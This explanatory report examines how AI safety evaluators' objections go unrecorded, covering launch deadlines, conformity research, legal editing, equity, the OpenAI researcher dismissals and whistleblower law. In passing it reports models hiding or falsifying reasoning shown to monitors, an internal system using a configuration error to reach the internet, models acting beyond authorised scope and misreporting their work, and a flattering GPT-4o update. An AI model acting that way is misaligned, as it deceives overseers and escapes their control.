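On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. That month, it also proposed that outside researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a separate open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

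A term requiring evaluators to disclose the limits of their evaluation is the easiest of these for a developer to accept, because it reveals no technical secrets. METR has already promised to do this for its work at Anthropic, where its report will describe "the scope, access, and other limitations", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A publication deadline is harder to accept, since the developer may have to answer an unwelcome finding during a product launch, which is also when the finding is most useful.

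Private interviews would most help staff who disagree with their employer, but they are hard to combine with OpenAI's attestation rule. If the engineer tells Apollo in private about the nine days without monitoring, Apollo cannot ask OpenAI to confirm it without revealing that somebody talked. In a small team, the company might quickly work out who. Access to the monitoring records would largely solve this, because Apollo could find the gap itself and publish it without mentioning the conversation.

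## Pressures that keep dissent out of the record

An objection can be missing from the record even if nobody deleted it or refused to publish it. The tester may have run out of time, decided after discussion that six colleagues couldn't all be wrong, or kept quiet because they needed the job. An auditor can't observe a decision to say nothing, but most of the pressures behind it leave evidence in dates, drafts and staff lists.

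### Launch deadlines

When a company sets the launch date first and testing runs late, testers usually finish the planned tests but skip repeating them, reading failed runs and rechecking odd results. Objections tend to come from that extra work. In the invented case, evaluator G found the flaw by reading the logs of 36 failed runs. With two days left, G might have had only the success count.

A deadline also shifts the burden of proof. Early in testing, the developer needs evidence that the model is below the threshold, but by the night before a launch, the objector needs evidence strong enough to justify a delay. Running the test that could provide this evidence would itself delay the launch.

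*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. One employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that an analysis after the launch found the model above OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion was "medium", which its rules allowed for a released model, so more time might not have changed the decision, but the testers could not have known that on launch day.

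The time available for testing seems to have shrunk further after that. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Deadline pressure shows up mostly in dates. An auditor can check whether the company set the launch date before the test plan, and whether reviewers had days or hours to comment on the draft. A lack of objections is weaker evidence of agreement after nine days of testing than after three months.

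David Robinson saw how this pace affected OpenAI's published safety reports. He led the writing of these reports, oversaw them for 12 launches, and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes at length. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing that as "the company sprints from one launch to the next," it fails to take the care he thinks it needs. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but current projects left him and his colleagues little time for anything else.

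Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people would have known how other industries handle objections. In the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compared AI companies with airports, where a mechanic can have a bad day without causing a disaster because someone else will catch the mistake. A dissent record needs the same redundancy, because some objections will be lost if recording them depends on one exhausted tester finding an hour to write them up.

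Robinson's complaint is about pace and overconfidence, not about anyone removing a particular objection from a report. It still deserves weight because few people knew the reports better and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

### Agreement in meetings

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student in a room with six to eight others who posed as volunteers but worked for him. The group looked at a line and said aloud, one after another, which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, but in 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's assistants all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Across 123 students, 36.8 percent of the answers in those rounds went along with the group.

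| Situation of the participant | Wrong answers in the rigged rounds |
|---|---|
| Answers alone | Under 1% |
| One other person, who answers wrongly | 3.6% |
| Two others, both wrong | 13.6% |
| Three others, all wrong | 31.8% |
| Six to eight others, all wrong | 36.8% |
| Hears a wrong group, then writes the answer privately | 12.5% |
| A wrong group, but one member answers correctly | About a quarter of the rate with a unanimous group |
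| A wrong group, but one member gives an even worse answer | 9% |

Answering privately in writing removed about two thirds of the errors. The remaining errors, a rate of 12.5 percent, came from people who had already heard the group, and some of them had probably begun to doubt what they saw. Evaluators who write down their estimates before the meeting also avoid this doubt, because they have not yet heard the group.

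The last row may be the most useful for a safety team. A second dissenter helped even when that person was more wrong than the majority, presumably because the others no longer all agreed. Someone who objects to a release for a poor reason may therefore make it easier for a colleague with a good reason to object as well.

It is easy to overstate how much conformity these experiments found. Nearly two thirds of the answers in the main version were correct despite the pressure, and about a quarter of the students never gave in. Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 later studies in 1996 and found that conformity in American experiments had declined since the 1950s. A Swiss replication published in 2023 still found an error rate of about 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent when participants earned money for correct answers.

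Asch's 36.8 percent conformity rate cannot be applied to a meeting at an AI company. His participants were students among strangers, with no discussion, no reputation to protect, and an answer they could see for themselves. Evaluators who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold have no such obvious answer, so moving toward the view of six competent colleagues can be good reasoning. Expertise may make evaluators more independent than Asch's students, while a salary and a shared launch date may make them less so.

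Companies often try to counter conformity by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 by comparing four kinds of dissenter in group discussions. One kind sincerely disagreed with the group, and the other three were assigned to disagree. Groups with an assigned critic either knew that the critic believed the assigned position, knew that the critic didn't, or didn't know the critic's opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any kind of assigned critic, even one who believed the assigned position. In a companion experiment, an assigned critic prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

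The volunteers were again students, and producing more and better ideas is not the same as making a correct decision about risk. A 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues was closer to working life, with 201 employees and managers making a business decision in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less biased toward information that supported their favorite option, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. An assigned reviewer can still be useful, especially one who has weeks to examine the evidence. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing group, whose written reviews go to the decision-makers, does much more than play a role in a meeting. But a developer that has both an assigned critic and a G should make sure that G gets to speak.

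An auditor can spot conformity by comparing private estimates from before and after a meeting. If all seven evaluators end up within five points of the most senior person's estimate, and they explain their changes with "persuaded by discussion" rather than citing a miscounted test or a new log, the meeting probably produced agreement without much evidence. A missing first set of estimates is also a warning sign.

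### Lawyers and editors

Lawyers' advice to raise concerns by phone can become a habit across a whole company. In 2008, Google, facing antitrust scrutiny, told staff in a memo to avoid speculation and to think twice before writing about "hot topics". It also set its internal chat to "off the record" by default, so messages disappeared within a day. In 2023, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve chats it had a duty to keep, though Google said it took its duties seriously. The dispute was not about AI safety, but most doubts about a model begin as speculation, so an engineer who has learned to keep speculation out of writing is likely to leave out those doubts too.

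These pressures leave traces that are easy to recognise. A tester posts a specific worry, a manager answers "let's discuss live", and the thread ends. Lawyers are copied on routine test results. A meeting about a disputed finding has a calendar entry and eight attendees but no notes.

If the objection does get written down, it still has to survive editing. Each editor may have a sensible reason for a small change, and none of them needs to intend to hide anything. G's point about the time limit might go through these stages:

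| Who edits | Text after the edit | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator G | "The test cannot support the claim that the model is below the threshold, because nine runs hit the time limit while still advancing." | First draft |
| Head of cyber testing | "The test may understate the model's ability, because some runs hit the time limit." | "Cannot" is too strong before the repeats |
| Lawyer | "Some runs reached the time limit, which may affect the results." | "Understate" sounds like an admission |
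| Communications editor | "As with any test, results depend on settings such as run length." | The public won't know what a run is |

The final version of the sentence is so vague that it would be true of any test. Anyone who compares it only with the lawyer's version will see a minor style edit, so an auditor needs the first draft. The auditor should look for numbers that were replaced with "some" and claims that lost their verbs.

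People also soften their own words before any editor sees them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for very advanced AI, said when he left in 2024 that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. Meyer also recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that was implicitly critical of the company. These cases concern press statements and research papers rather than system cards, but staff who see a board member criticised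 over a paper are likely to draft more carefully.

### Equity and departures

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests in stages. An employee waiting for a large block of shares has a reason not to quarrel with management. Shares also tie the employee's wealth to the company's valuation, which a published objection could damage. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned.

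Evaluators may keep an objection to themselves even if they doubt that the company would retaliate. A good objection mostly benefits the public, while any harm from raising it falls on the objector, so even a small chance of losing a promotion can outweigh the benefit. The best sign of this pressure is a difference between the record and the exit interviews. For example, if people who signed off on five releases without comment say on their last day that they had doubts about three, the record is incomplete.

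The record also changes when people who object leave, even if everyone who stays is honest. The seven evaluators in the invented case had a mean estimate of 17.9 percent, above the developer's action line of 15. Without G, the mean of the other six was 10.8. If G had resigned a week earlier, the developer would not have applied the stronger safeguards under that rule, even though nobody had changed their mind. Nobody left would have been able to judge whether the answers to G's open objections were any good.

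OpenAI had a wave of such departures in 2024. By August, about half of its safety-focused staff had left within months, according to Meyer. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling highly capable AI, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving, and his plans included studying poetry.

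Not every departure removes a dissenter. Brundage left on good terms, and OpenAI offered him funding and early access to its models for his independent work. People who leave can also reach a wider audience. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views. But former employees generally can't take the logs with them, so the public hears only a broad warning, and the company loses track of the specific objection. An auditor should therefore ask which evaluators have left since the last release, what they had objected to, and who took over their open entries.

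In another variation of his experiment, Asch gave the participant an ally who left halfway through the session for an appointment. Errors rose after the ally left, but less than when the ally stayed and switched to the majority. A dissenter who leaves may still have some influence on those who remain, though one session with students is weak evidence about research teams.

### Secrecy and the dismissals at OpenAI

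Some objections need outside advice. A staff evaluator who suspects that a new training method will make a model harder to monitor may want to ask the few researchers who study the question, several of whom work elsewhere. But the developer has good reason to keep the method secret. If the developer's rules don't make clear what staff can discuss and with whom, the evaluator has to risk their job by asking or drop the question.

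OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, made this risk concrete. The dismissals became public on October 1, 2026. The most detailed account is the Wall Street Journal's, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak had co-led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. During the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed that companies avoid these designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed the OpenAI proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised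 him to talk to Greenblatt.

Korbak was on the OpenAI team that worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the chats with him were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

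OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they replied in an open letter published on October 8, saying they had acted within "the working norms of the time". They denied being the source for The Information. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and keep up open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. Greenblatt has also denied leaking anything to the press.

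OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for doing so. They also agreed with the letter's claim that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment.

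Both OpenAI and the researchers have some evidence in their favor. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from these researchers. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent, as thezvi records. A company that suspects a leak can hardly ignore disappearing messages to the suspected source. In the researchers' favor, contact with outside evaluators was part of the job, at least for Korbak. He described disappearing messages as basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI said that the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only reason for the dismissals.

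The explanation for Wang's dismissal is the hardest to follow. She said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email inbox. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it nearly a year earlier. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, but she did not publicly explain what the problem was.

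The public still doesn't know what the further breach of trust was, whether it applied to all three people, or who gave the story to The Information. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, a normal policy that may also protect the researchers. Without an independent review of the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a dismissal was justified or based on a pretext.

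Whichever account is right, disappearing messages should concern auditors because they remove a technical disagreement from the record as thoroughly as a manager's phone call does. If Korbak and Greenblatt argued on Signal about what the Hugging Face logs meant, that exchange may be gone.

### Why a dismissal can silence others

Employees who don't know why their company dismissed a colleague have to guess, and a reasonable guess can silence them even if the dismissal was fair. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the company punishes people who object. Suppose also that companies that punish objectors have a 30 percent chance of dismissing a prominent critic in a given year, while fair companies have a 5 percent chance, because critics sometimes break rules too. Among 1,000 companies, 60 of the 200 that punish objectors would dismiss a critic, and so would 40 of the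 800 fair ones. Since 60 of those 100 dismissals would come from companies that punish objectors, a dismissal should raise the employee's estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent. The employee may then decide to keep quiet, even while believing that this dismissal may well have been justified.

The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a general denial has little effect. Every company would deny retaliation, so a denial doesn't help the employee tell companies that retaliate from those that don't. Evidence of a specific offence that would get anyone fired, critic or not, would bring the estimate back down.

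Vague rules add to the problem. Even someone who believes the three researchers broke a rule, but doesn't know which one, will avoid anything similar to what they did, which could include ordinary calls with METR. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey, but his account fits what one would expect. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

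The letter therefore also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which thezvi called a key early test. OpenAI could do this with little effort and without revealing anything about the three cases. For example, it could list the approved messaging apps, name a person who answers questions about contacts within a day, and promise not to discipline anyone for following that person's written answer.

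If a dismissal discourages evaluators from dissenting, the number of objections in the dissent file should fall. If evaluators filed about ten objections per major release before the dismissal and two afterwards, with similar models and amounts of testing, the drop more likely reflects reluctance to object than a sudden improvement in the tests. A fall in the number of questions put to outside evaluators would also suggest reluctance. An auditor needs several releases to see such a trend, since a difficult model followed by an easy one could produce the same drop.

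### What staff tell reporters

When internal routes look risky, people may talk to journalists instead. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, 2026. The article reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

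The article is evidence of wide disagreement, but readers can't weigh it as they could a dissent record. The sources are anonymous, some may not work at the two companies, and "many employees" could mean thirty or a thousand. The article doesn't identify any evaluation or disputed claim. It also describes open debates inside the companies, so some of these people may well have objected internally too. If the companies keep proper files, an auditor could check for entries on hidden reasoning from the months before November. If there are none, that would suggest people felt safer talking to Axios than writing to their own safety team.

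OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

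Staff at leading AI companies do not seem afraid to express general worry under their own names. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the speed of AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). Wang estimated that 8 to 10 percent of all employees at these companies had signed. But signing a letter that one's own chief executive has signed is much easier than writing that an upcoming release rests on a faulty test, so a company can have hundreds of openly worried employees and an almost empty dissent file.

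### A release that test results stopped

Safety concerns sometimes stop a release despite these pressures. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and getting it to persist when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, an improvement customers would notice, but OpenAI still withheld it.

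The decision is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts the launch first. OpenAI made it two years after the nine days of GPT-4o, while under far more commercial pressure. Infobae reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that it now demands stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training.

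The circumstances favored caution more than usual, though. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so customers would still have a model to use if it waited. Days earlier, it had disclosed that its models had accessed publicly available information on the websites of two federal agencies, and its executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A release that went wrong that month would have done OpenAI a lot of harm. The same test results might have led to a different decision at a quieter time, or if a rival had been about to launch.

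It is also unclear how much dissent the decision involved. The tests produced a bad result and the company accepted it, which is easier than accepting an objection to a good result. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite some testers' doubts, because the formal results looked good. To compare the cases, an auditor would need to know when someone first reported the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and whether anyone argued for launching it anyway.

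## Legal protection and reporting channels for staff who dissent

In most of the United States, a company can lawfully dismiss an employee for disagreeing with it. Employment there is usually "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without a good reason, as long as the reason isn't unlawful. Whistleblower laws make it unlawful to punish an employee for certain reports of concern, called protected disclosures. An evaluator's protection depends on their job, what they believe, and whom they tell.

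### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI tied departing employees' equity to non-disparagement agreements that made them promise never to criticise the company. Those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although nearly $2 million of his equity was at stake. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the promise.

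In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved legal conduct.

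The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Employees would have to judge when those channels had failed, and a company could reasonably fear that some would decide too early.

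According to the National Whistleblower Center, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company was using restrictive agreements to silence people. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including through confidentiality agreements. No equivalent federal rule covered reports about dangerous AI.

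### The laws compared

Three laws and one federal bill matter most to an evaluator at a large AI company.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | New York's general labor law | Federal bill, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | Employees, contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
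| What they must reasonably believe | There is a danger of catastrophe, or the company broke the state's AI transparency act | The company broke EU law in an area the directive covers | The company broke the law, or there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The company broke federal law, failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or left advanced AI open to theft |
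| Whom they may tell | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Supervisors and public bodies | Supervisors, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees, on top of remedies under other laws | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

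### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed on September 29, 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The new protection applies only to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include catastrophic harm from a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A staff evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. The definition may exclude an engineer who helps train the model and notices a flaw in the test, or a communications editor who sees a warning removed from a draft.

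A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

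The other is that the developer violated the transparency act that SB 53 created. This includes failing to follow its own published safety framework, because the act requires large developers to comply with theirs. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, though only the attorney general can sue for it. The more specific the framework, the more an evaluator can safely report, which unfortunately gives developers a legal reason to write vaguely.

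An ordinary internal objection can be a protected disclosure if an employee makes it to a manager, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. But the coordinator who collects evaluators' private judgments may have no authority over them and no power to investigate. A developer that wants entries in its dissent record to count as protected disclosures should give the coordinator written authority to investigate.

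Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and staff need only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation to use it. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. This schedule suits a slow investigation better than a dispute over a launch. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, so under this schedule a monthly update on an objection could have arrived after the release, and the directors might not have heard of it until months later. SB 53 does not require a company to pause a release while it investigates.

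If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, but must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge can issue a temporary order before trial, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights.

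The burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 would make retaliation easier to prove, but only if her report qualified, and a child-safety concern about a consumer product would probably not involve a catastrophe on the scale the law requires.

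Employees outside the "covered" group can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older whistleblower law. It protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised SB 53 but called its secure channel and its required notices of employees' rights a step forward. From January 2027, the attorney general must report every year, in anonymised form, on the disclosures the office has reviewed, which should provide some evidence of how much employees use the law.

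### The EU directive and the AI Office's channel

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and suppliers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Since August 2, 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, although some member states may be late in putting this into national law. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act that day, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

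The directive treats both illegal conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as breaches. This helps an evaluator whose employer follows the letter of the Act but designs its tests to find nothing. The evaluator still has to connect the concern to a legal rule, because danger alone isn't enough. The directive protects people who go public only in limited cases, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

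People who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can report to the AI Office anonymously, in any EU language and with supporting documents, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions without identifying themselves. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells them within 14 whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It should give them feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

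An evaluator in San Francisco can use this channel but probably lacks the protection that goes with it. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the directive's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts fall under EU law. California's list of recipients for protected reports doesn't include foreign regulators either, so the evaluator would have only anonymity to rely on.

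### New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version has no whistleblower section of its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed a section that had covered employees, contractors and subcontractors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports the removal but dates it to an earlier amendment.

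Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects workers in every industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They don't have to identify a broken law or predict 50 casualties, but they generally must make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body. For an evaluator who fears a serious but lawful danger, New York's general law is probably better than California's AI-specific law.

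The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply a similar standard nationwide and extend it to national security dangers. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and a private arbitration clause would not block a claim. The bill has no provision for unvested shares, so a dismissed employee might have to persuade a court to include them in the damages.

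AIWI wants Congress to strengthen the bill by banning agreements that discourage reporting and letting courts step in once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. It also wants protection for people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked companies for similar protection.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if it hasn't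 passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so an evaluator deciding in December whether to speak up cannot count on its protection.

Congress could also weaken the protection that California staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would federalize the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A reworked version would override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so whether its employee protections survived would depend on the bill's final wording.

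### A misjudged threshold

Evaluator G, from the invented case, found that nine failed runs had hit the time limit while the model was still making progress. Suppose G works in California, and the chief safety officer refuses to repeat the runs and releases the model without the stronger safeguards. Nobody has broken a law, but G thinks the company has misjudged the threshold.

G is a covered employee, but the objection may not qualify for protection. G wrote that the test could not support the company's claim, and put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 50 percent. A court might decide that a 50 percent chance of such a dangerous ability gives reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger, or that G had shown only that the test was weak. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so courts have had little time to settle questions like this.

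G would also need to explain how one attack could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted only that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face would probably not have met this threshold. In New York, G would still have to believe in a specific danger, but it could be much smaller.

G would be better protected if the developer had written a more precise safety framework. If it had promised to treat a threshold as crossed whenever testing could not rule that out, G could report a violation of the framework, and therefore of state law. If it had promised only to run tests and make a decision, a bad decision would still comply. If G accepted the test results but thought the product wasn't worth the remaining risk, SB 53 would protect G only if G could describe that risk as a specific and substantial danger.

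### A false statement in a system card

Suppose that evaluator H reads in the published system card that "no evaluator objected to the test design", but has seen G's objection in the dissent record. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so H is firmly protected if the test concerns such a risk. H needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

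The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might cover an editor who had never seen the record. H should therefore start by reporting the statement to a manager in writing and citing the entry. That report is protected too, and a company that reads it and leaves the sentence in place would struggle to claim good faith. A communications editor who isn't a covered employee could make the same report under section 1102.5. If the statement also misled investors, H could go to the SEC, which sometimes pays rewards for such information.

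H's position is much weaker if the card is vague instead of false. The sentence "As with any test, results depend on settings such as run length" is true, even though it hides G's objection. H could argue that it is misleading, but would need some basis for thinking that it gave readers a materially wrong idea of a catastrophic risk. Redactions are easier to challenge because a developer generally has to describe the type of redaction and the reason for it. The developer may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets or security, but H could report an unexplained redaction as a violation.

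### A draft sent to an outside evaluator

In the third case, evaluator J doubts the argument in a draft risk report and emails the draft, without the company's permission, to a friend at an outside testing organisation. SB 53 doesn't protect J, even if the draft contains false statements, because the friend isn't someone the law allows J to tell. The federal bill wouldn't protect J either. The EU directive would protect J only if the email met the strict conditions for going public, and a private request for a second opinion almost certainly doesn't.

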